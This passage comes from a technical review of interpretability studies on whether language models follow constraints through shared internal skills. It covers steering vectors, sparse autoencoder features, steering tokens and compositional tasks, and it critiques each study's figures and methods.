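Rana also replaced the activation at the answer position in one layer with the activation from the run without the ban. In successes, replacing it in the last layer raised the word's probability by 0.38. This result is less informative than those from earlier layers, because the last activation fully determines the next word's probability, so replacing it must undo the ban. Replacement at layer 25 or before raised the probability by at most 0.07 in successes, so the final two layers could still suppress the word.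 In failures, replacement at layers 20 to 23 already lowered the probability by 0.05 to 0.14. The boost from naming the word therefore seems to arise before most of the suppression.

We would expect this order if exclusion reused the machinery of inclusion, with the model first representing the named word as a candidate and then suppressing it. But the MLP steps also push towards the word without the ban, because the question already makes the word likely. Rana didn't test an instruction to use the word. A direct comparison would need four versions of each question, with the word required, forbidden, mentioned neutrally or left out. Researchers could then remove the parts of the model that carry the named word to the late layers. If inclusion and exclusion share these parts, the model should get worse at obeying both instructions. The neutral version would show how much of the effect comes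 from the word simply appearing in the prompt.

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that forbidden concepts often remain readable from a model's activations while the model avoids them, even when the prompt never names them. The paper suggests this is because a model may need to represent a concept in order to avoid it. If so, following instructions to include a concept and to exclude it would share at least one component, a representation of that concept. However, an indirect description in the prompt could also make the concept readable, whether or not the model uses that representation to check its answer.

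Avoiding a word may also take more than weakening the model's representation of it. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 4B play Taboo in Italian, describing a target word without using any of a list of related words. The model avoided the forbidden words on 34.0% of cards when the prompt didn't mention the ban and on 91.2% when it did. Steering the model away from the features for those words, without stating the ban, raised the rate from 34.0% to 55.7%, about 38% of the improvement from stating the ban.

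The steering was fairly crude, so prompts may still work through the same features. For each word, the team chose the feature that was most active when the model read the word, but that feature may have little influence on whether the model writes it. They also averaged the features' vectors. Averaging five perpendicular vectors cuts each one's strength to a fifth, although scaling up the average could compensate.

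Alternatively, obeying and disobeying may involve different features instead of opposite ends of one. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2025) take this view in *Sparse Activation Editing for Reliable Instruction Following in Narratives*, adjusting the features of stories that follow instructions separately from those of stories that break them. If they are right, the features for "use the word" and "avoid the word" could be largely distinct even if both instructions rely on the same representation of the word. This might also explain why Rocchetti and Ferrara's analysis grouped inclusion with exclusion in only one of three models.

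### From overlap to a shared skill

The amount of overlap depends on the autoencoder as well as the model. A small autoencoder might have one feature for length limits, while a larger one might have separate features for word limits and character limits. The same activations would then show complete overlap in one analysis and none in the other. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) notes that autoencoders trained with different random seeds often learn different features.

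In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for features that Gemma 2 2B used in four kinds of task: copying a word from earlier in the prompt, assigning labels defined in the prompt, applying made-up rules, and translating. They kept features active in at least 90% of examples. With the same model and tasks, the largest overlap between any two tasks was 0.13 for one type of autoencoder and 0.40 for another.

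Low overlap is also weak evidence of separate mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) searched for the parts of a model responsible for copying, using words of different frequencies. The resulting circuits varied, but the attention heads that do the copying were concentrated in the parts that all the circuits shared. An overlap score that counts every part equally could miss this.

Hoang and colleagues went further and set the selected features to zero. Removing nine features for the labelling task reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average, so the first nine contributed something that other active features don't. Removing the selected features reduced accuracy more than removing similarly active ones in all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder.

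They removed each set of features only on its own task, so these results don't show that the tasks depend on the same features. Removing the shared features on both tasks would test this. With the autoencoder that gave an overlap of 0.40, copying had five features and labelling had nine, so the two tasks shared four. Removing those four should damage both tasks if the shared features matter, while removing the five that only labelling uses should mainly damage labelling.

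Researchers could test constraints this way by adapting the writing experiment suggested at the end of the previous section, removing features selected using word limits phrased in many ways. Counting compliant answers is better than looking for the same change in logits across prompts, because Hoang and colleagues found that removing a feature for copying or rule-following usually affected different words in different prompts.

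Removing features could make the model break "under 50 words" and "under three sentences" together just by making its answers longer, even if it can still track length as well as before. Testing minimum limits would reveal this, because longer answers meet them more often.

| What the removal does | Word maximum | Word minimum | Sentence maximum | Sentence minimum | Formal tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
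| Damages a shared length skill | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls | No change |
| Damages only word limits | Falls | Falls | No change | No change | No change |
| Makes answers longer | Falls | Rises | Falls | Rises | No change |
| Damages compliance in general | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |

The entries show the expected change in pass rate compared with removing equally active random features. The constraints need to be hard enough that the model doesn't meet them by accident. Researchers would also have to check that the model can still write coherent answers, since general damage to its writing would produce results like those in the last row. If word-limit compliance itself didn't fall, the test would be uninformative, because split features or other parts of the model might have compensated.

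## Adding steering vectors for several constraints

Adding a steering vector tests whether shifting a model's activations in one direction is enough to make it meet a constraint, whereas removing features tests which parts of the model are needed. If researchers add the vectors for two constraints at once and both take effect, the model can combine whatever processes the two vectors trigger. This is composition in the sense of meeting several constraints in one answer.

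### How two vectors add

Stolfo and colleagues build a constraint's vector u from the average difference between activations with and without the constraint, scaled to length one. For format constraints, the amount they add depends on the activation h at each token. They add c·u, where

c = z − h·u

and z is the average of h·u over prompts that state the constraint. If z is 5 and the current token has h·u = 2, then c is 3. If the token is already at 6, c is −1. Other studies add the same amount everywhere.

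The angle between two steering vectors partly determines whether they interfere with each other. For example, if the activation is (3, 4) and the vectors are the perpendicular directions u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0, 1), adding 2u₁ gives (5, 4). The projection on u₁ rises from 3 to 5, and the projection on u₂ stays at 4. If u₂ is instead (0.5, 0.87), which has a cosine of 0.5 with u₁, adding 2u₁ also raises the projection on u₂ from about 5 to about 6, an increase half as large as the one along u₁. Adding both vectors at strength 2 then raises each projection by 3, compared with 2 when the vectors are perpendicular. With a cosine of −0.5, each would rise by only 1.

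This kind of overlap is easy to correct. For example, at a cosine of 0.5, adding each vector at strength 4/3 raises both projections by 2. Overlap is a serious problem only when two vectors are nearly parallel or nearly opposite.

Perpendicular vectors can still interfere, because a transformer rescales the activation before each attention and MLP step. The activation (3, 4) has length 5, so its second entry is 0.8 of its length. Adding 2u₁ gives (5, 4), which has length 6.4, so the second entry is now only 0.62 of the length. A weak vector barely changes the length of an activation with 4,096 entries, but a strong one can make everything else much smaller after rescaling, including the other constraint's vector.

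### Format, length and words

Stolfo and colleagues steered Phi-3, Mistral 7B and two Gemma 2 models on prompts from IFEval. They chose the layer for each vector by trying several on held-out prompts and checking that the text stayed fluent. If no layer helped, they left the model unsteered for that constraint.

When 163 format prompts left out the constraint, the models met it about 10% of the time without steering and about 30% of the time with steering. The 10% were met by chance, as when an answer happened to contain no commas. When the prompts stated the constraint, the models met it 60% to 90% of the time without steering. Adding steering then noticeably improved two of the four models, and only Phi-3's improvement was statistically significant.

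To control length, the team built one vector from requests such as "The answer should be brief" and set its strength by hand. Phi-3's plot for a film about dreams and superpowers had 324 words without steering, 81 at strength 20 and 23 at strength 40. They then used the vector at strength 20 on 200 requests with a limit of one to five sentences, and compliance improved significantly for every limit.

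So one vector helped with a related constraint type, as we would expect if the types share a skill or if the model has a universal mechanism. But shorter answers satisfy more upper limits whatever the mechanism, and this vector did not encode whether the limit was two sentences or five. The model may not have become any better at keeping track of sentences.

Stolfo and colleagues found that twenty example prompts were enough to build a vector for including a particular word. But adding a vector built from exclusion prompts, such as "ensure the word does not appear", raised the forbidden word's scores and made it more likely to appear. They reduced the word's use by subtracting the vector for including it instead.

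### Setting a property without following an instruction

The failed exclusion vector suggests that steering and written instructions can work through different mechanisms. A written ban often succeeds, as it did in most cases in Rana's experiment. Yet adding only the change that a ban makes to the activation at the end of the prompt pushes the model towards the forbidden word. Something else must suppress the word, perhaps later layers, where Rana found most of the suppression, or attention to the ban itself, which is not in a steered model's prompt. Subtracting the inclusion vector avoids the word by weakening it directly.

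The same result is some evidence that the constraints to include a word and to exclude it share a representation of that word, since researchers can use one direction for both by reversing its sign. This representation is specific to one word, though, so it is narrower than the intermediate skills in the third hypothesis.

Steering also works on models that have had little training in following instructions. Stolfo and colleagues took vectors from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and added them to the base versions, which had only learned to continue text. This improved compliance with format constraints, and in the 2B model these vectors worked better than the base model's own. A base model can evidently write JSON or lowercase text once the right vector is added to its activations. Instruction tuning may mainly improve how the model turns a written request into the right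 activations, a step that steering skips.

Some constraints seem to need more than a constant steering vector. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested five constraints: all lowercase, exactly one sentence, no commas, a question at the end, and the closing sentence "Hope this helps!". They built their vectors from 1,014 questions with and without each constraint, then steered the models on another 1,014 questions that did not state the constraint. A program checked whether each answer met the constraint, and a language model judged whether the answer was coherent and addressed the question.

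| Model | No steering | Best internal method | Constraint written in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.2% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% | 28.0% | 90.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.5% | 34.0% | 89.9% |

The internal methods included mean differences, probe directions and, on Gemma only, sparse features. They worked best for the lowercase constraint, but all scored 0% on every model for the fixed closing sentence.

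Stolfo and colleagues also had trouble with required closing sentences. They attributed this to averaging, which lost the wording because each prompt required a different sentence. RealControlBench always used the same sentence, so averaging can't be the reason there. Timing is a more likely reason. Lowercase applies to every token, so adding a constant vector suits it. A closing sentence has to appear once, after the answer is complete, and a vector strong enough to produce it would probably produce it too early or damage the rest of the text. Given a written instruction, the model can apparently produce the sentence at the right time. Researchers could test this explanation by adding the vector only when the model is about to end its answer.

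### Steering towards success in general

Heo and colleagues used a different kind of steering direction, taken from the probe that predicted whether an answer would meet its constraint, so it represented success across five constraint types rather than any one property of the text.

| Model | Success without steering | After a random shift | After a shift along the probe direction |
|---|---|---|---|
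| Llama 2 7B | 57% | 55% | 59% |
| Llama 2 13B | 61% | 54% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 56% | 64% |
| Phi-3 mini | 71% | 63% | 74% |

Random shifts made results worse, so comparing the last two columns overstates how much the direction helps. Compared with no steering, it raised the success rate by two to six percentage points. If the test used all 500 prompts in the dataset, that is 10 more successes for the smaller Llama model and 30 for Mistral. The quality of the answers didn't fall.

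Two features of the method may have kept the gains small. The team shifted activations in the last layer, where a change can affect only the scores of the next tokens. They also steered along a probe's direction, but Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for steering is usually closer to the difference between class averages.

Even a larger effect wouldn't be strong evidence for a universal mechanism, because this direction hardly predicted success on constraint types outside its training set. An average gain over five types could also come from only one or two of them. A better test would be to fit the direction on four types and steer on the fifth.

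### Two vectors in one answer

Stolfo and colleagues tested pairs of vectors on Phi-3 only, combining format with length in one experiment and lowercase with a forbidden word in the other. They added each vector at the layer that had worked best for it alone, because earlier research had found that merging several vectors into one mostly failed. Steering raised the pass rates for both constraints in each pair, whether or not the prompt also stated them.

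These per-constraint pass rates, however, don't determine how often an answer met both constraints. If steering produces the right format in 40% of answers and the right length in 60%, the joint pass rate could be anything from 0% to 40%. If the two successes were independent, it would be 24%. A joint rate near zero would mean that almost every answer met exactly one constraint, so the vectors' effects were not combining.

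Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, tested four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They added a steering vector for the answer's language at an early layer and one for its brevity at a middle layer (layers 6 and 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B). Each vector worked alone at a suitable layer and strength. Used together, the vectors generally scored lower than a prompt asking for a short answer in the target language, and the results varied widely between languages.

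Like separate pass rates, the score in this study can be well above zero even when no answer satisfies every constraint. Kang and colleagues averaged the scores for language, brevity and relevance over all answers, then took the harmonic mean of the three averages. Suppose all the answers are relevant, but half are in German and as long as usual, and the other half are in English and extremely short. The averages are 0.5, about 0.5 and 1, so the overall score is about 0.6, although no answer is both German and short.

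Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors combine better the closer they are to perpendicular. The cosine between the language and brevity vectors was near zero in most layers but slightly positive in late ones, and they attribute the pair's uneven results to this overlap. They call the evidence for this preliminary, and there are two reasons for doubt.

The overlap is in late layers, but the team added neither vector there. It was also larger for languages that need more tokens to express the same text, and the brevity score counts tokens. If the usual English answer has 300 tokens, a steered English answer with 60 tokens scores 1 − 60/300 = 0.8. The same text in a language that needs twice as many tokens scores only 0.6. Such a language could therefore have both a higher cosine and a lower score without any interference between the vectors. (Token counts don't explain why steering did worse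 than prompting, since a prompted answer in the same language has the same disadvantage.)

### When perpendicular vectors fail

A larger study found that vectors can combine badly even when they are nearly perpendicular, with cosines close to zero. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, combined nine target languages with 14 behaviours in nine models. The behaviours included formality and humour, along with safety-related ones that aren't constraints in the usual sense. Adding the vectors at constant strength in every layer gave an average score of 49.6, compared with 72.4 for written instructions.

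General damage to the model may explain much of this. On four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, two Llama models averaged 70.7% without steering, 62.3% with one constant vector and 41.6% with two. The first vector lowered the average by 8.4 points and the second by another 20.7, so the models may withstand a small disturbance but not a large one. Rescaling could contribute, because adding a large vector in any direction shrinks the relative size of everything else in the activation. If general damage is the cause, the failure has little to do with whether the two constraints share a skill.

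Gurgurov and colleagues replaced the constant strength with a gate, a small learned function that sets the strength from the current activation:

strength = w·h + b.

Each vector has its own w and b at each layer, and the model and directions stay fixed. A gate can apply its vector strongly where the text is drifting into English and hardly at all where it is already German.

| Method | Average score for a language plus a behaviour |
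|---|---|
| Constant strengths | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Written instructions | 72.4 |
| Second gate trained with the first one active | 78.3 |
| Both gates trained together | 82.5 |

The separately trained gates are the best test of composition here because each was trained without the other. They recovered much of the loss but still did worse than written instructions. The gates trained together learned from example answers that showed the same combination the team later tested. Their high score shows that fixed directions can produce both properties after training on the pair, but not that two separately learned abilities combine that well without such training.

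Gurgurov and colleagues also report that joint training reduces cancellation between the vectors, but their measure can also rise when the vectors become more unequal in strength. The measure is the length of the combined push divided by the sum of the two separate lengths, and it rose from 0.765 for separate gates to 0.793 for joint ones. Two perpendicular pushes never cancel, yet their ratio is √2/2, or 0.71, when their strengths are equal and √10/4, or 0.79, when their strengths are 3 and 1. The reported rise could simply mean that one vector more often dominates the other at a given token.

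Another of their measurements bears on whether steering starts the same process as an instruction. They used the logit lens to compare next-token probabilities in the last five layers of steered models with those of the same models under written instructions. They measured the difference by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. For combinations, the divergence was 10.59 without steering or instructions, 9.02 with constant vectors and 5.98 with joint gates. Constant vectors therefore closed about 15% of the gap and gates about 44%. Some of the remaining gap may come from the models writing different texts. Still, a steered model can produce text with the requested property while its internal predictions remain far from those of a model following an instruction.

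### Learning how to combine constraints

In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) steered the model through its input instead of its layers. A steering token is an artificial word whose learned vector replaces a written instruction in the prompt. To train one, the team ran the same model with the instruction and with the token, and adjusted the token until the model's next-word probabilities were similar in both cases.

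They trained tokens for 15 constraints on language, word count, letter case and number of sentences. They then froze these tokens and trained a composition token to go between two of them, using pairs drawn from 11 of the constraints. They left the other four (German, title case, 70 to 90 words, and three sentences) out of the composition training. Unlike the scores above, the results are joint pass rates, because an answer counts only if it meets every constraint.

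| Method (Qwen3-8B) | Pairs from the 11 constraints | Pairs with a held-out constraint | Triples with a held-out constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned composition token | 90.9% | 76.9% | 59.5% |
| Written instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% | 54.0% |
| Steering tokens joined by the ordinary word "and" | 82.9% | 66.4% | 47.1% |
| Steering tokens side by side | 81.3% | 62.1% | 33.2% |
| Merged weight changes | 81.5% | 44.8% | 17.6% |
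| Summed activation vectors | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

A steering token alone succeeded 94.7% of the time on the 11 constraints and 83.2% on the four held-out ones. If successes were independent, pairs from the 11 would succeed about 90% of the time, pairs with one held-out constraint 79%, and pairs with two 69%. Success rates with the composition token match these predictions, so combining two constraints adds almost no failures beyond those on each constraint alone. Without the composition token, pairs from the 11 fall well short of 90%. Success rates with written instructions are also close to what independence predicts, which agrees with the results of Harada and colleagues.

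The composition token has therefore learned something that applies to constraints outside its training pairs. The evidence does not fully support Radevski and colleagues' description of it as a general operator for composition. On Qwen3-14B, adding a fourth constraint (JSON) gave a joint pass rate of 53.5%, compared with 64.4% for written instructions. Changing the order of the tokens moved the rate by 60 points on average, whereas an operation that simply combined its inputs would give the same result in any order. The advantage over written instructions also disappeared in some other models, including Llama 3 8B, where pairs with a held-out constraint reached 67.0% with tokens and 67.8% with instructions.

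Steering tokens probably work much like instructions. The token for French is closest to the ordinary word "French" among the model's input vectors, and the tokens for word ranges are closest to numbers such as "50". The model processes steering tokens through all its layers, so it does most of the combining itself. The results are therefore good evidence that models can combine constraints, but weak evidence about whether internal vectors for constraints can be added together.

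The team added all the activation vectors at layer 10 with the same strength, which is a harsh test of addition. The answers averaged 1.1 out of 5 for quality, which means the text was mostly broken. The single-constraint results don't include these vectors, so it's unclear whether they failed because they were combined or would have failed alone. Stolfo's and Kang's vectors, added at separately chosen layers, did not break the text in this way.

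### Separate vectors and shared skills

If two steering vectors still work when added together, that is evidence that the model can run two processes in one answer. But most of the pairs in these experiments combine unrelated constraints, such as writing in lowercase and avoiding a certain word, or answering in German and keeping the answer short. For those pairs, we would expect the same result whether the model has an atomic representation of each constraint or builds them from shared skills.

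Similarities between related constraints would be more useful. Two studies report some, but both findings have simpler explanations. Radevski and colleagues found that their tokens for constraints of the same kind, such as languages or word ranges, cluster together. But each token started training as the average of the embeddings of the words in its instruction, so similar wording alone would put related tokens close together.

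Kang and colleagues found cosines of about 0.6 to 1.0 between the vectors for different languages in early layers, and lower cosines in later layers. They built each vector by subtracting the average activation for English from the average for the target language. If the averages for German, French and English were perpendicular vectors of equal length, the languages would share nothing, but German minus English and French minus English would still have a cosine of 0.5 because both subtract the same English vector. Only the excess over 0.5 could therefore indicate a shared representation, and part of that excess may be a general difference between English and other languages. "Answer in German" and "answer in French" also differ only in the language they name, so even a real overlap would be within one type of constraint.

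A steering vector for the size of a length limit could test whether the model represents word limits and sentence limits in the same way. Researchers could subtract the mean activation for "under 200 words" from the mean for "under 50 words", then add the difference to the model's activations on prompts that say "under 20 sentences". If the representation is shared, the model should write as though the sentence limit were lower. Researchers would also need to add the vector on prompts with no limit. If those answers became shorter by the same proportion, the vector would only be making answers shorter in general.

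## Small tests of whether models compute intermediate steps

Nobody knows in advance which internal skills a formal tone or a word limit requires, so researchers can't easily say what a probe or a steering experiment should find. Simpler tasks avoid this problem. To give the Spanish for the opposite of "bogus", a model could first find the opposite, "authentic", and then translate it as "auténtico". If it works this way, researchers should be able to detect "authentic" in its activations before it produces the translation.

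### Two routes to the same answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, built 18 tasks of the form

y = g(f(x)),

where f turns the input x into an intermediate result and g turns that result into the answer y. In the example, f finds the opposite and g translates it. Other tasks go from a film to its director to the director's birth year, or add 100 to a number and double the result. Each prompt gave ten solved examples, showing only x and y, followed by a new x. The model had to infer the task from the examples.

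The main analysis used Llama 3 3B and the logit lens, which turns an activation into a ranking of likely next words. At each layer, Khandelwal and Pavlick recorded the reciprocal of the intermediate result's rank, so first place scores 1 and tenth place 0.1. Each example's score is its highest value across layers. They analysed only examples where the model could do both the whole task and each step alone, and only the 12 tasks with at least ten such examples.

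"Add 100, then double" is a useful task to work through because its examples are spread between the two routes. For x = 250, there are three ways to reach the answer, 700.

| Route | Numbers that the logit lens should show |
|---|---|
| Through f(x): add 100, then double | 250, 350, 700 |
| Through g(x): double, then add 200 | 250, 500, 700 |
| Direct | 250, 700 |

For scoring, either 350 or 500 counts as an intermediate result, so the first two rows both count as compositional processing. On the direct route, neither number ranks near the top in any layer.

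The model handles some tasks the same way in almost every example. The logit lens showed an intermediate result in nearly every example of the opposite-to-Spanish task, but in almost none of the film-to-birth-year examples. The model can apparently give a director's birth year without representing the director in any form that the logit lens can read.

Over all tasks, 82% of examples scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. Khandelwal and Pavlick describe this as a two-peaked distribution, but the reciprocal scale exaggerates the split. An example falls between the two cut-offs only if the intermediate result's best rank is between third and tenth among Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens. Even if a single mechanism spread the best ranks evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 88% of examples would fall outside that range. The sharp contrast between tasks is better evidence for two mechanisms.

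A route that looks direct may still be compositional, because the model could store the intermediate result in a form that doesn't resemble any output word, and the logit lens would miss it. To test whether the intermediate results that the lens can read affect the output, Khandelwal and Pavlick copied activations between tasks that share f but not g. Suppose one run finds the German for the opposite of "philosophical" ("practical", then "praktisch"), and another finds the Spanish for the opposite of "bogus". If an activation copied from the German run into the Spanish run carries "practical", and the later layers translate whatever they receive, the Spanish run should answer "práctico".

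In the tasks with opposites, the score for the original answer fell by 0.95 on average, while the score for the new Spanish answer rose by 0.20 and the German one by 0.24. So the later layers sometimes translate the opposite they are given, but the copied activation removed the old answer much more reliably than it produced the predicted one. The activation also seems to have carried some information about the German task.

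Answering directly, without computing the intermediate step, isn't clearly less accurate. Across tasks, accuracy correlated only weakly with the strength of the intermediate signal (r² = 0.22), and the signal was also present in many wrong answers.

The direct route resembles an atomic representation, since the model handles the whole task as one unit even though it can do both parts separately. So even if a model has simpler skills from which a constraint could be built, researchers can't conclude that it builds the constraint from them.

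### How the arrangement of word vectors predicts the route

A model may skip the intermediate step when one simple operation is enough for the whole task. Suppose the input vectors for two words are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the vectors that the model uses to score their answers are (4, 3) and (3, 4). Adding (3, 3) to each input vector gives the vector for the right answer.

Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted one such vector for each task on 100 examples and measured how close it came to the right answers on the rest. The intermediate signal was weaker in tasks where the vector worked better. How well the vector worked accounted for about 65% of the variation in the signal between tasks (r² = 0.65). The r² was between 0.61 and 0.75 in four other models, but it fell to 0.30 when the researchers read the activations with a different method.

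There are only twelve tasks, and three of them differ only in the language of the translation. The best-fitting vector is also just the average answer minus the average input, so shuffling the answers among the inputs doesn't change it. Because birth years have similar vectors, adding one fixed vector might give a result close to all of them without using any information about the film. The measure would then partly reflect how similar a task's answers are to each other. Researchers could check this by testing the fitted vector on films paired with the wrong years and seeing how much worse it does.

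Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that models treat whatever they learned to represent well in pretraining as a basic unit, and compose the rest. If this holds for constraints, a common request such as "use bullet points" would have its own representation, while a model would assemble an unusual one from parts. The same model would then use atomic representations for some constraints and shared skills for others.

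### Why knowing both steps may not be enough

During pretraining, models usually learn a composite task at the same time as its component steps or later, but a model that can do each step separately may still fail the composite task. Among examples where a model gets both steps right separately, the compositionality gap is the share where it fails the composite task. For Llama 3 3B, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. On four representative tasks, it fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, which did no better than the 70B model.

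Part of this gap may come from how the researchers posed the tasks. Inferring "opposite, then Spanish" from ten examples is harder than inferring "opposite" alone. When the researchers stated the operations, as in "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster with model size but didn't disappear. They also required an exact match, so a model that chose a different but correct opposite of "bogus" would be marked wrong.

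In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed these complications by training a small transformer from scratch on 40,000 made-up facts. The facts were strings of symbols, but two of them could stand for "Ana's employer is Brix" and "Brix's home city is Lund". A two-hop question would then ask for the home city of Ana's employer, and Brix is the bridge that connects the two facts.

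The model learned every fact individually, but it was also trained on two-hop questions that used only 95% of the facts. The team then tested it on new questions, some of which used the remaining 5%. The last column below gives the results for a modified design that shares weights between layers.

| Fact for the first hop | Fact for the second hop | Accuracy, standard model | Accuracy, shared weights |
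|---|---|---|---|
| Practised in two-hop questions | Practised | 100% | 100% |
| Known only on its own | Practised | Over 80% | 97% |
| Practised | Known only on its own | Near 0% | 97% |
| Known only on its own | Known only on its own | Near 0% | 84% |

The standard model failed on two-hop questions whenever it had never used the second fact in such a question before, even though it could recall that fact correctly on its own. It failed because of where in the network the fact was stored. When a question needs only one fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers mostly convert it into an output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge, which is readable by layer 5 of 8, and the upper layers must then look up the second fact. If the model has stored "Brix's home city is Lund" only in the lower layers, the upper layers can't look it up once the bridge has been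 found.

Several experiments support this account. Blocking attention from the second relation to the bridge's position in layers 6 to 8 reduced two-hop accuracy to almost zero, whereas the equivalent block hardly affected single facts. Training only the upper layers on the neglected facts, in the form of internal vectors, substantially improved the failing cases without any extra two-hop questions. Making the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four also worked, since anything the model learns in the lower half is then available in the upper half. (The 84% may come from a deeper network, because an appendix puts the figure for the original size at about 60%.)

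With real facts in ordinary language, the shared-weight models scored 74% to 79% when only the first fact had appeared in combinations during training, and 62% to 66% when neither had. So sharing weights can help with more than symbols, but these were small models trained for this task. Ordinary pretraining also doesn't divide facts so cleanly into those that appear in combinations and those that never do.

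If the same thing happens with constraints, a model could have two skills but fail to combine them because one produces its result after the layers that need it. Writing the intermediate result down would solve this, because the result re-enters the model as an ordinary token at the first layer. This may be one reason reasoning models have smaller gaps. In Khandelwal and Pavlick's tests, the gap was 41% for DeepSeek-V3 and 31% for DeepSeek-R1, and 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini. These models are now old, and o4-mini may differ from GPT-4o in ways besides reasoning.

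### Combining skills shown in the prompt

Models can also learn simple skills from examples in a prompt. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 12 open models could combine two such skills in nine composite tasks. Symbols indicated which operations to apply. In one task, an asterisk meant "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash meant "swap the words".

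| Part of the prompt | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Simple example: opposites | `* Dry Lie` | Wet Stand |
| Simple example: swap | `Sad Less #` | Less Sad |
| Composite example | `* Eager Proud #` | Humble Listless |
| Question to answer | `* Rich Humble #` | Proud Poor (correct answer) |

Adding composite examples improved the answers, as expected, but adding examples of the simple tasks usually made them worse. Llama 13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% when the number of examples of each simple task rose from 2 to 30.

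The wrong answers suggest why, since models often carried out only one of the two operations. They gave opposites alone more often when the prompt contained more examples of opposites. Which examples they imitate seems to depend largely on the symbols. When the team used unrelated symbols in the composite examples and the question, adding simple examples had little effect.

Liu and colleagues' accuracy figures don't support their conclusion that models generally fail to recognise the composition. With two composite examples and 60 simple ones, a model that imitated a random example would treat the question as composite only 3% of the time. The models answered between 33% and 81% of the composite questions correctly in that setting, so they must often have recognised that these questions needed both operations, even though the simple examples interfered.

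Showing the intermediate result in the composite examples did not reliably fix the problem. For `* Grow Respect #`, a model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect" as its first step. It then only had to swap the two words, but it also replaced them with their opposites again and answered "Respect Grow".

The team then rewrote every example to show where each skill belongs. Examples of opposites showed steps 1 and 2 and had question marks at step 3, while examples of swapping had question marks at step 1 and showed steps 2 and 3. Averaged over the 12 models, accuracy was 63.6% with ordinary examples, 66.7% with intermediate results and 73.4% with aligned steps. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model that did slightly better with unaligned intermediate results (92.2%) than with aligned steps (91.3%), so some stronger models may not need the alignment.

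Labelling each example as simple or composite helped much less, by about three percentage points on average across nine models, and extra simple examples still did harm. Knowing the step at which to use a skill apparently mattered most. But the researchers supplied this information, so the result shows only that models can use skills in an arrangement someone else has worked out, not that they can find the arrangement themselves.

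The team's mathematical analysis shows that the right arrangement reduces the number of examples a learner needs for long chains. If each step is one of eight operations, there are 8⁵ = 32,768 possible five-step chains. A learner that treats each chain as a single task must choose among all of them, and the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to the number of steps. A learner that can match examples to steps makes five separate choices among eight operations, and the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

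### Readable information and wrong answers

*Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reports a different kind of failure, in which models represent a combined meaning internally but often answer questions about it wrongly. One set of questions tests whether adding an adjective preserves an implication. For example, someone who set a new record set a record, but an alleged thief may not be a thief. Another set tests whether the adjective carries over to a broader category, since a red car is a red vehicle but a small elephant is not a small animal. A third, with only 45 items, tests whether models correctly judge a trenchcoat to be closer to a coat than a turncoat is.

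Dhar and colleagues tested 12 models from four families and found no consistent benefit from larger size or instruction tuning. Llama 2 7B's score on the implication questions fell from 78.0 before instruction tuning to 18.0 after. Probes still did better than a random baseline in every model, so Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models reliably encode compositional information but don't reliably use it.

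The scores suggest that much of the failure comes simply from models giving the same answer to every question. On the questions about broader categories, five of the 12 models scored exactly 33.33, which is the weighted F1 score for a constant answer when both answers are equally common. On the implication questions, three models shared the top score of 78.49, which a constant answer would earn if it were right for about 85% of the items. Large differences between models may therefore reflect which answer they tend to give, and even the best scores may involve no composition.

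The comparison with probes is also uneven because, for these two sets of questions, the researchers trained the probes on labelled examples (the datasets provide about 4,500 and 60,000), whereas the models had to answer from a prompt. A probe could learn, without combining either word with a noun, that "alleged" usually breaks the implication and "new" usually preserves it. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that their probes can't show whether a model uses the information. The study is at most weak evidence that models compose meanings internally and then fail to act on them.

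### Chained and simultaneous constraints

Most of these tests chain functions, using one step's output as the next step's input, and have a single correct answer, y = g(f(x)). The constraints in a typical prompt must instead all hold for the same text, and usually many texts satisfy them. An email's formal tone, for example, isn't an input to its word limit, so there may be no intermediate result for a logit lens to detect.

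In a chain, a model that gets the director wrong will probably get the birth year wrong too, but with simultaneous constraints, an email can be too long and still have the right tone. Simultaneous constraints can also contradict each other, so Vasileva had to filter out impossible combinations. A chain doesn't need this filter as long as each function accepts the previous one's output.

*Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) introduced ComplexBench, which includes both simultaneous constraints and sequential tasks. Its "And" type asks for several constraints at once, such as a news summary in bullet points and within 100 words. Its "Chain" type asks for tasks in sequence, such as giving the Mona Lisa's date, then its background, then its impact. This example isn't a strict chain, because the model doesn't need the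 date to describe the impact. The "Selection" type comes closer. It might ask for a description in English if a painting contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise, so the model has to determine whether there is an animal before it can choose the language. According to Wen and colleagues, IFEval and FollowBench contain only the "And" type.

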